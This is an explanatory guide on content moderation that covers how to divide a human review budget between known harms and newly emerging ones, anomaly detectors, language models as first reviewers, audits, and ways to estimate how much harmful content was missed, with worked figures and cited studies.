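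To prevent this, the forum can keep flagged posts out of the reference data until someone has reviewed them. It can also run a second detector that compares new posts with a fixed set of vetted ones. When the forum names a new harm, it can search the reference data for earlier examples and remove them. Grouping also helps, because a harm that spreads quickly looks less unusual over time but forms a growing group, which an analyst could spot on a map like Clio's.

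Wrong labels can do more lasting damage. Suppose 180 posts in a group offer cheating programs, and the other 20 are complaints from players who lost to cheaters. If a moderator gives the whole group one label, all 20 complaints are mislabeled in the same way, and the classifier may learn that any mention of cheats is harmful and flag more complaints. The error can grow if the forum trains the next version on the classifier's own labels. Weekly retraining of that kind worked in the *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* experiments mainly because the labels were nearly always right.

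AdaptiveGuard could have the same problem because no person checks a flagged prompt before the model learns from it. The published tests don't show how serious the problem would be, since they used only actual jailbreaks. In live traffic with one new jailbreak per 1,000 prompts, about 97% of the updates would use prompts that aren't new jailbreaks. If the system treated those prompts as unsafe too, it would mostly learn to block customers who write unusual prompts.

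Tamkin and colleagues note that a group's description may not fit all its members, and Anthropic takes no automatic enforcement action based on Clio's groups alone. For the same reason, the forum can label posts one at a time and include the complaints as harmless examples. It also needs a human-labelled test set that it never trains on, with plenty of harmless posts that resemble the new harm. If an update raises the false positive rate on those posts, the forum should keep the old classifier until somebody has checked the labels.

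## Dividing a review budget

The more time a moderation team spends looking for new harms, the less it has for known ones. If the team only counts finds, looking for known harms will seem far more productive. In the example below, a reviewer finds a known harm in every two or three uncertain items, but has to read about 500 anomalies to find a new one. The team therefore has to decide how much the first example of a new harm is worth before it can divide its reviews sensibly.

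### A million items a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 items a day, and ten of them are examples of one new harm. All numbers for this service are hypothetical. The table compares random review with an anomaly detector at two thresholds.

| What reviewers read | New-harm items | Harmless items | Reviews per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in random order | 10 | 999,990 | 100,000 |
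| Anomalies, loose threshold (50% recall, 1% false positive rate) | 5 | 10,000 | 2,001 |
| Anomalies, strict threshold (20% recall, 0.1% false positive rate) | 2 | 1,000 | 501 |

The number of reviews per find is 1 divided by precision. When harm is rare, this is close to the false positive rate divided by (base rate × recall). For the loose threshold, that gives 0.01 / (0.00001 × 0.5) = 2,000 reviews per find.

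With 2,000 reviews a day, the team could read a fifth of the loose list and expect to find one new-harm item. It would do better to read the whole strict list first, which takes 1,002 reviews and yields two. The other 998 reviews would go to items between the two thresholds, where three of the 9,003 are new harms, or one per 3,001 reviews. The expected total is about 2.3 new-harm items a day.

A team that reads only the strict list may never see some harms, though. A recall of 20% could mean that every example has a one in five chance of crossing the threshold, in which case the team will soon see one. It could also mean that the detector always flags one version of the harm and never the others. A different harm might always score just below the threshold and never reach a reviewer. Reading a few items from the lower band every day is therefore worthwhile.

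The figures in the table's last column are also correct only if reviewers recognise the new harm every time they see it. If they notice it only half the time, those figures double.

### Reading one item per group

Grouping similar flags can reduce the number of reviews needed much further. Suppose the 10,005 items on the loose list fall into 200 groups. If the five new-harm items have a group to themselves, a reviewer who reads one item from each group will find the harm within 200 reviews.

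If the five harmful items are instead in a group with 45 harmless ones, one random item from that group has only a 10% chance of being harmful. Reading ten items from each group raises the chance of finding the harm to 69%, but takes 2,000 reviews. Reading 2,000 random items from the ungrouped list would give a 67% chance, so grouping hardly helps when harmful and harmless items are mixed this way.

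Grouping can also make the loose threshold the better choice. The strict list contains only two examples a day, which may be too few to form a group. The loose list contains five a day, or 35 a week, so pooling a week of flags would give the software a better chance of separating them.

### What each share buys

Suppose the service also receives 10,000 items a day with known harms. It automatically removes everything with a high classifier score and leaves the rest up unless a reviewer removes it.

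| Classifier score | Items | Known harms | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 7,200 | 90% |
| Uncertain | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| Low | 988,000 | 1,200 | 0.1% |

Automatic removal alone has a recall of 72% on known harms. The new harm gets low scores, like the offers of a cheating program on the video-game forum. Here is one way to divide the 2,000 reviews, with the anomaly reviews drawn at random from the strict list:

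| Share | Reviews | Precision | Effect on known harms | New-harm finds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 200 | 1% | Almost none | 0.002 |
| High scores | 300 | 90% | Restores 30 wrongly removed items; recall unchanged | 0 |
| Uncertain items | 900 | 40% | Raises recall by 3.6 points | 0 |
| Anomalies | 600 | 0.2% | Ignored here | 1.2 |

This example has only one new harm, so coverage is either 0% or 100%. The anomaly share has an 84% chance of finding the harm on any given day. The random share would take about 500 days on average to find it, but its main purpose is to measure what the other shares miss.

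Spending all 2,000 reviews on uncertain items would raise recall on known harms to 80%, but the team would never find the new harm. If all the reviews went to anomalies instead, the team would make 2.3 finds a day, and recall on known harms would stay at 72%. OpenAI's mixture had the first three shares but not the fourth, and Markov and colleagues say computing limits kept them from exploring diversity sampling.

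### Evidence on sending uncertain items to people

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues compared two of these shares directly in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from news sites. Each classifier could send between 0.1% and 20% of the comments to a moderator. One strategy sent the comments with the highest toxicity score p, and the other sent those with the highest p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5.

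They define review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong. If the moderator is always right, then

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency.

For example, if a classifier is 95% accurate, sends 2% of comments for review, and is wrong about 40% of those, the combined accuracy of the classifier and reviewers is 95.8%.

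Sending moderators the comments the model was uncertain about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to this strategy improved the combined system more than any change of model did. The result was less clear on the news comments. With standard training, the toxicity strategy became more efficient once moderators reviewed about 2% of comments, but the uncertainty strategy still gave a better combined AUROC.

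The study's simulated moderators never made mistakes, so the gains would probably be smaller with real ones. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of comment if a service needs a moderator's approval to remove content. The hypothetical service removes high-scoring items automatically, so it has less reason to review many of them.

### Why the first example is worth more than the hundredth

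After finding one example of a new kind of harmful content, the team can write a rule, search old content for similar items and start training the classifier. The hundredth example makes the classifier only slightly better.

Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, give a way to measure how the value of repeated finds declines. They study searches for rare items of several kinds, such as promising drug compounds, and value x finds of one kind at log(x + 1). The first find is worth 0.69 and the hundredth 0.01, about 70 times less. One find of each of seven kinds (4.85) is worth more than 100 finds of a single kind (4.62).

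The same formula can compare two reviews at the hypothetical service. Suppose the team already has 1,000 examples of a known harm. An uncertain item has a 40% chance of being another example, so reviewing it is worth about 0.0004 on average. An anomaly from the strict list has a 1 in 501 chance of being the first example of the new harm, so reviewing it is worth about 0.0014, or 3.5 times as much.

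That answer depends on the formula. Nguyen and Garnett also tried the square root of x, which makes the first find only 20 times as valuable as the hundredth. With that formula, the uncertain item is worth about three times as much as the anomaly. The mathematics can't settle which formula suits moderation, so choosing one means judging how bad it would be to miss a new harm for another month. Both formulas also leave out severity and the immediate benefit of removing a harmful post.

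Nguyen and Garnett's search method doesn't transfer directly either, because it assumes the number of kinds is known in advance. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result. A team will therefore have to adjust its shares by trial and error.

### What a human review costs

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with language models on 1,500 videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable content. The reviewers watched at most the first 60 seconds of each video.

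| Reviewer | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | $56 | 4 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 2 cents |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |

A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' work to measure their accuracy, a method that may favour people over models. The models are also old now. Their mistakes included classifying a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content, and two models made the same mistake with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

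At 65 cents a review, one find would cost about $325 from the strict list, $1,300 from the loose list and $65,000 from random review. If reviewers earned $20 an hour, 65 cents would pay for about two minutes of their time, and the 2,000 daily reviews would take about 65 hours. Short text posts would probably take less time to review than videos.

If reviewers work 40 hours a week, the service would need about 11 of them, or one for every 2.7 million items a month. That is roughly in line with Facebook's ratio. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 2023 figures from Facebook of about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or one for every four million.

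These figures do not include the harm to reviewers. Levi and colleagues note that disturbing content has had "documented negative impacts on their well-being", but do not quantify them. How reviews are divided affects how much of this content reviewers see. In the hypothetical service, they see about 630 harmful items a day, 270 of them from the high-score share. Cutting that share from 300 reviews to 100 would spare them 180 harmful items a day without lowering recall, but would leave 20 wrongly removed posts unrestored.

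### Language models as first reviewers

Platforms are already moving content review to AI. Meta wants AI to handle more than 90% of review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports a similar change at TikTok.

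Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta's percentages are about violations of its existing rules, so they don't measure how well the systems would detect a harm that no rule covers.

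*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe. The prompts for the first three models included Bluesky's rules.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
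| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 4, using its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With fewer than 30 unsafe posts, one post changes recall by about four points. The researchers also labelled the posts themselves instead of using professional moderators. Still, the general-purpose models found several times as many unsafe posts as Bluesky did.

Adding detailed rules to short category descriptions roughly halved the number of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A new harm has no detailed rules yet, so a model looking for it would probably raise more false alarms than these results suggest.

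With the fullest instructions, a run over all 4,000 posts cost about $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or 1.2 to 1.6 cents a post. At those prices, the hypothetical service could screen the 10,005 anomalies it flags each day at the loose threshold for about $120 to $160, compared with $6,500 for human review. Screening all 1,000,000 daily items would cost $12,000 to $16,000. A language model therefore makes more sense as a second step after the anomaly detector than as a replacement for it.

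### What the first reviewer misses

How much this saves depends on the model's mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on seven safety benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The next table applies three models' average error rates to the loose list, assuming people read only the items a model passes on.

| First reviewer | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Items passed to people | Human reviews per find |
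|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10,005 | 2,001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 8,485 | 1,840 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 982 | 430 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% | 574 | 150 |

Llama barely reduces the cost per harmful item found because it flags nearly everything. OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items but still reduces that cost by nearly 80%. For this job, a low false alarm rate matters more than a low miss rate, as long as the misses are spread across different harms.

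With a new harm, they may not be. If the model doesn't classify offers of cheating programs as harmful, it will dismiss all five examples every day, and the team will never see one. ShieldGemma, a guard model whose policy covers only four types of harm, had this kind of gap in Hu's results. It missed 50% of harmful items overall and most of those in BeaverTails, which has a broader list of harms. The model may also raise more false alarms on anomalies than on ordinary posts because anomalies are unusual.

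All four guard models in Hu's test had fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but in the other study, Llama Guard 4 did much worse on Bluesky posts than the general-purpose model it came from. Hu's items included many chatbot prompts and responses, the kind of content guard models are made for. Teams should test any first reviewer on their own content.

The prompt can affect the results too. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of error changed in four of 12 tests.

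People can check the items on which the model is least confident, but this misses the mistakes it makes confidently. When people reviewed the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the other half was 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 17.3% overall, and still 24.7% for OLMo. Adjusting the models' confidence to match their accuracy didn't help to choose items for review, because it left the order of the items unchanged.

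In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's decision is wrong and needs human review. For GPT-4o mini's decisions on text, the small model sent 148 items to people, while the best simple confidence rule sent 331. They report that expected cost fell from $132 to $38.

The real saving is probably much smaller, because the paper's formula counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice. It adds a cost for each missed mistake and also subtracts the same amount for each one caught. A review costs about 64% as much as a mistake, so sending an item to a person saves money only if the chance of a mistake is above 64%. The published scores imply that about 105 of the 148 items, or 71%, were mistakes. Counting only the reviews and the remaining mistakes, the new method costs about $118, which is slightly less than the $127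 for trusting the language model every time and much less than the $207 for the simple rule.

By the same test, no anomaly would ever go to a person, because only about one in 500 is harmful. Spending part of the budget on anomalies makes sense only if finding the first example of a new kind of harm is worth much more than correcting an ordinary mistake. At 65 cents a review, finding that example would have to be worth at least $325.

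The language model in their system can mark an item as lacking evidence or as not settled by the policy. Items that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, while items that the policy doesn't settle prompt a change to the policy or more training. A cluster of the unsettled items would be a good place to look for a harm that the rules don't cover. Bachar and colleagues didn't test the system for that purpose, and fewer than 5% of items received either label.

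### Moving the shares

Fixed daily shares of the review budget waste reviewers' time when traffic changes. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from deciding without one exceeds a penalty for delay. The penalty rises with the number of similar posts already waiting, so the algorithm becomes more selective as the queue grows. It also sends some posts for review mainly because their labels would improve later decisions, but lets only one such post wait at a time. Lykouris and Weng argue that reserving reviewers for labelling can leave some of them idle.

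Their support comes from proofs and simulations. The algorithm judges each post by its type, so a new harm that looks like a harmless type would get no special attention, and reviewers still need some time reserved for anomalies. A weekly minimum would avoid most of the waste. The hypothetical service could require 4,200 anomaly reviews a week instead of 600 every day, and let reviewers switch to uncertain items when the anomaly list is short.

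The following rules would help the team to adjust the shares:

- Judge each share by its last reviews, because the average hides falling returns. The strict list gives one find per 501 reviews, but the next items down give one per 3,001.
- Don't react to a single week. An anomaly share that averages six finds in five days will often produce as few as two or as many as ten.
- After a first find, move some reviews to similar items. Among unmoderated Bluesky posts that closely resembled moderated ones, 34.6% were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. The rate for a new harm with one known example would probably be lower.
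- Once the classifier can detect the new harm, return those reviews to the search for others.
- Move reviews to anomalies for a few days when user reports rise sharply. Yan (2023), in *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection*, describes a similar system at Uber, where an unexpected rise in payment fraud alerts analysts to look for a new pattern.

Some problems look like a badly sized share but need a different solution:

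| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Users keep reporting new harms that reviewers never saw | Too few anomaly reviews, or a detector that can't measure the difference | Test the detector before adding reviews |
| Reviewers keep seeing the same harmless novelty | Outdated reference data | Update the reference data and leave the share alone |
| Nearly all high-score reviews confirm the classifier | Too many high-score reviews | Keep a small sample and move the rest |
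| New labels for uncertain items no longer improve the classifier | Too many uncertain reviews, unless they are still removing many harmful posts | Move some to anomalies |
| People find harm among items that the language model dismissed | A blind spot in the first reviewer | Send more dismissed items to people and revise the prompt |
| Flags wait for days | More flags than reviewers can handle | Raise the threshold or review by group |

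A week without any new harms is hard to interpret, because there may have been none to find. To check, the team can remove a known harm from the reference data and plant, say, 20 varied examples of it. If the detector really has 20% recall at the strict threshold, there is only about a 1% chance that it flags none of them. If it does flag none, the detector needs work and extra reviews won't help. If it flags some but reviewers mark them harmless, the reviewers need better guidance or more time for each item.

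## Estimating what was missed

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor had to update its guard model for 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and that an automated system completed 14 of the updates. The 15 include only threats that somebody noticed, so 14 out of 15 isn't recall.

A team can't calculate recall on unknown harm from labelled data, because nobody has labelled the harm that everyone missed. The labels it has can also make its classifier look better than it is. If 980 of the 1,000 harmful items in a labelled set came from the classifier's own flags, its recall on that set will be at least 98%, however much it misses elsewhere. A team can still measure parts of the problem.

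### Hiding a known harm

One test is to treat a known harm as new. The team picks a category, such as gambling, and removes every example of it from the classifier's training data, the detector's reference data and the data used to choose settings. The team then refits both models and measures how much of the gambling content the models flag at the threshold it plans to use. MOOD, with its seven unseen kinds of failure, was a test of this type.

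Removing only some of a category's examples from the training data can overstate how well a classifier would detect that category if it were new. Fomin tested a classifier on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. It caught 71.1% of the requests when one collection was removed from the training data and 44.6% when both were. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in material such as emails, removing the whole category lowered recall by a percentage point or less, so the effect depends on how closely the collections resemble each other.

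Another test is to train the classifier on all the data from before a chosen date and run it on all the data from after, as in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. A random split puts posts from the same weeks in both sets, which gives the classifier information it wouldn't have in use. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of split using small pretrained language models.

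| Posts | Period | F1, random split | F1, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| English, abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The later posts in the first row don't seem to have been inherently harder. A larger model that hadn't been trained on any of this data scored 71.5 on them, compared with 64.3 on the random test set. The Chinese result shows that a long period doesn't always mean a large drop. Jin and colleagues suggest that this collection may have changed less because it covers only sexism.

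Both tests are limited to harms that people have already found and named. Even a split by date includes only the later harms that people discovered before the test was built. The designers' choices also affect how hard the test is. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), a study of hate speech, warns that random splits often overestimate real-world performance and that its own deliberately difficult splits probably underestimate it.

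### Leaks in the test

The language model that supplies the embeddings may have been trained on examples of a hidden category. If a team removes gambling from its own data, for instance, the model's pretraining data may still include thousands of gambling advertisements.

The evidence on how much this matters comes from images and is mixed. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that a pretrained model's accuracy was about 14 points higher on test images that had near-copies in its pretraining data. Widely copied images may also be easier to recognise, so the copies may not explain the whole gap. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tested this more directly by pretraining one model with the supposedly new classes and another without them, and the results hardly differed. Near-copies of the test items therefore look like a bigger danger than general familiarity with a category.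 The safest test items are harms that first appeared after the embedding model's training cutoff.

A leak can also lower an anomaly detector's measured performance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test of a document detector that treated memos as the new class but left memos in the reference data. The detector rated the test memos as ordinary, and its AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos from the reference data and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911. A simple classifier trained with the labels scored 1.000 on the leaked version and 0.985 on the corrected one, so comparing the two methods on the leaked data would have made anomaly detection look useless.

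A difference in source can distort the result too, as it may have done in the tests on offensive tweets.

### Random audits

In a random audit, people review items drawn at random from all traffic, whatever their anomaly scores. If a share p of items is harmful, the chance of seeing none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on p when an audit finds no harmful items.

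The hypothetical service with 1,000,000 items a day devotes 200 reviews a day to randomly chosen items. The table shows what the service could conclude if those reviews never found a new harm.

| Reviews with no find | Time needed | Upper limit on the rate | New-harm items a day that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 day | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 18,200 | 91 days | 1 in 6,100 | 165 |
| 300,000 | About 4 years | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

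Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cost about $195,000 at 65 cents a review. If the audit finds one case, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of items reviewed.

The limit assumes that reviewers recognise every new harm they see. If they recognise a new harm only half the time, the limit doubles to 6/n. It is also an average over the whole period, so a four-year audit could easily miss a scam that was common for one day.

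### Audits that favour risky content

An audit can find more harm with the same number of reviews by choosing suspicious items more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, the team records each item's chance of selection and gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen.

Pinterest does this every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Prevalence here means the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. In Pinterest's usual setup, an item's chance of selection is proportional to

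views × (classifier score + a small constant).

The constant gives every viewed item some chance of being sampled, even if its score is close to zero. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples weighted only by views.

This method is less suited to harms that the classifier misses. If two items have equal views, one that scores 0.02 is about 45 times less likely to be chosen than one that scores 0.9. If reviewers find a violation that scored 0.02, it counts about 45 times as much as one that scored 0.9, so a single violation can shift the estimate substantially. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did.

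Anomaly scores can guide an audit in the same way. Suppose the hypothetical service divides its audit as efficiently as possible between the 10,005 items on its loose anomaly list and the rest of its traffic. If the list contains half of the new harm, the audit needs 40% fewer reviews than a random one for the same margin of error. If the list contains 90% of it, the audit needs 83% fewer. The team won't know the reduction in advance, because it depends on the list's share of the new harm, which is the recall the team is trying to estimate.

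YouTube estimates the share of views that break its rules by sampling from five groups of views, four sorted by risk score and one for videos without a score. Barnett (2021) assessed the method for Google in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, using an invented population in which 0.2% of views break the rules. With a sample of 4,000 views, the estimated rate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to match that. In the invented population, the lowest-risk group contained a fifth of the violating views and received about half the reviews. YouTube's published estimate of the actual rate for early 2021 was 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

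Meta also samples views, taking more of them from places where violations are more common. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company gives only an upper limit for very rare violations. Its example is a limit of 0.04%, which a simple random sample of 7,500 views would give if it contained no violations. Two people may review a sampled item, and a third settles any disagreement. The figures exclude private messages on Messenger and Instagram.

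### What these audits leave out

Platforms count views because a widely seen post can do more damage. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* contrasts a video that gets 100 views over more than a day with one that reaches thousands of people within hours. Counting views is a sensible way to measure exposure, but a scam sent to 20 people will hardly affect the estimate.

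These audits count only violations of existing rules, which is a more serious limit for anyone looking for new harms. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's rate as the share of views that violate its guidelines, excluding spam. An audit like this would not have counted the cheating programs on the video-game forum. Reviewers therefore need an option for "harmful, but no rule covers it".

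Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If r is the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Suppose 0.1% of views are violating, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The measured rate is then 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. The formula recovers the true 0.1%, but only if the team knows f accurately. For a harm found in 1 in 100,000 views, a 1% relative error in the estimate of f would be as large as the harm's true rate. For harms this rare, people should check every apparent violation instead of relying on the correction.

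Pinterest uses a language model for most of the labelling and has people check a random sample. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the expert-labelled examples the company uses as its standard.

### Overlap between two detectors

Two detectors that search the same content can provide an estimate of the total, using a method that biologists developed to count fish and waterfowl. Suppose one detector finds 40 harmful posts, another finds 30, and 12 posts are on both lists. The first detector found 12 of the second one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all harmful posts, its 40 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

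estimated total = finds by A × finds by B / finds by both.

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 posts, so they missed an estimated 42. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Webster and Kemp (2012) derive more exact formulas in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*. Their formula for searches that stop after a set number of finds gives 55 missed posts, with a standard deviation of 26.

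The method assumes that every post is equally easy to find and that the detectors work independently. Suppose another 100 harmful posts are worded so ordinarily that neither detector can flag them. The counts of 40, 30 and 12 don't change, so the estimate stays at 100 and recall still seems to be 58%. But the true total is 200, so recall is actually 29%.

The estimate is also too low when some posts are merely harder to find. Suppose 100 posts are easy and 100 are hard, and each detector independently finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each detector finds 70 posts, and 37 of these are found by both, which gives an estimated total of 132. Together the detectors have found 103 posts, so recall appears to be 78% when it is about 52%. Two detectors that use the same embedding are especially likely to miss the same posts.

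Detectors that specialise in different harms find few of the same items, which makes the estimate of missed content too high. If a forum removes the classifier's flags from its anomaly queue, the two lists will have no items in common, and the formula will divide by zero. The forum should compare the original lists before separating the queues.

People also need to remove the false positives from both lists. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision. With a precision of 50%, the estimate would be twice the true total.

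### Planted items

The team can use planted items to check whether a week without finds means anything. It can also use them to measure recall, because it knows how many there are. Software engineers have studied inspections the same way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected them.

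Suppose the hypothetical service removes a harm from its training and reference data, then plants 50 items that imitate that harm. The items go through the detector and the review queue, but users never see them. The detector flags 20, and reviewers mark 15 of those as harmful. Recall is 40% for the detector and 30% for the whole process.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real examples exist. If the same process found 12 real examples of a similar harm, 30% recall implies about 40 in all. With only 50 planted items, the 95% range for recall is 19% to 44%, so the total could be from about 27 to 63.

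That range assumes the planted items are as varied and as hard to find as the real ones. If the team wrote all 50 from five templates, the effective sample size is closer to five than 50. Planted items also can't represent a harm that nobody on the team has imagined.

### Reports and time to detection

Users often notice a new harm before the detector flags it. Sangfor learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, whose detector flags unusual prompts. It flagged nothing in two of the three new harm categories, both of which were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language.

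A simple measure is the share of new harms that a team's own search found first. If the team named 15 new harms in a year and users reported nine of them first, its share is six of 15, or 40%. Its real coverage is lower if there are harms nobody has found. User reports also have gaps, because people rarely report content they went looking for, such as cheats for a game. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

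After naming a harm, the team can search old content for earlier examples. If the forum's team finds 60 old offers of cheating programs, and the detector flagged nine of them according to the logs, recall on those offers was 15%. The search will mostly find posts that resemble the known example, and deleted posts may be impossible to recover.

The oldest example also provides a starting date for measuring time to detection. For one harm, the record might look like this:

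| Event | Date | Days since first appearance |
|---|---|---|
| First known example | 1 March | 0 |
| Detector flags an example | 3 March | 2 |
| Moderator recognises the harm | 12 March | 11 |
| Updated classifier goes live | 20 March | 19 |

Here a better detector could save two days at most, while faster review could save nine.

Published response times often start from a later point. Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours to update the guard model, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, but that time is counted from when staff begin confirming a threat. When Sangfor's software looks for unnamed harms, there is also no review of a group of unusual conversations until it has at least 30 members. On the hypothetical service, the loose threshold flags five examples of the new harm a day, so a group of 30 would take six days to form. The strict threshold flags two a day, so the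 group would take 15 days.

Average detection times also leave out harms that nobody has found yet. Suppose ten new harms appear in a year, and the team finds six of them after 5, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 90 days. The median is 20 days. If the other four each take more than 90 days to find, the median for all ten is 65 days. Teams should therefore group harms by when they first appeared and recalculate the averages for past periods as they find more.

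### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but reviewers see only the top of the ranking. On the hypothetical service, 2,000 reviews a day cover 0.2% of the items. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and perform very differently in that small part:

- Detector A ranks nine of the ten new-harm items above everything else and the tenth below everything else. Its AUROC is 0.90, and reviewers find nine items.
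- Detector B ranks all ten just below the top 10% of harmless items. Its AUROC is also 0.90, and reviewers find none.

A low base rate also reduces precision, even at an AUROC of 0.99. If the scores of harmless and harmful items follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC can catch 83% of harmful items while flagging 1% of harmless ones. About 99% of its flags would be correct on a test set that is half harmful, but only about one in 1,200 would be correct on the hypothetical service.

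Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) argue in *TESSERACT*, a study of malware detection, that test data should contain a realistic share of malware.

### What to report

An honest evaluation would include these figures:

- recall for each hidden category at the threshold in use, with a note of what the team removed from the training and reference data;
- precision in the live review queue, with the number of reviews per find;
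- the number of random items reviewed, the number of new harms found among them, and the resulting upper limit;
- the share of planted items that the detector flagged and the share that reviewers recognised;
- any overlap estimate, with the reasons for thinking that the two detectors have different blind spots;
- the number of new kinds of harm found, and whether users or the team found each one first;
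- the median and longest times from first appearance to detection, grouped by when the harms first appeared.
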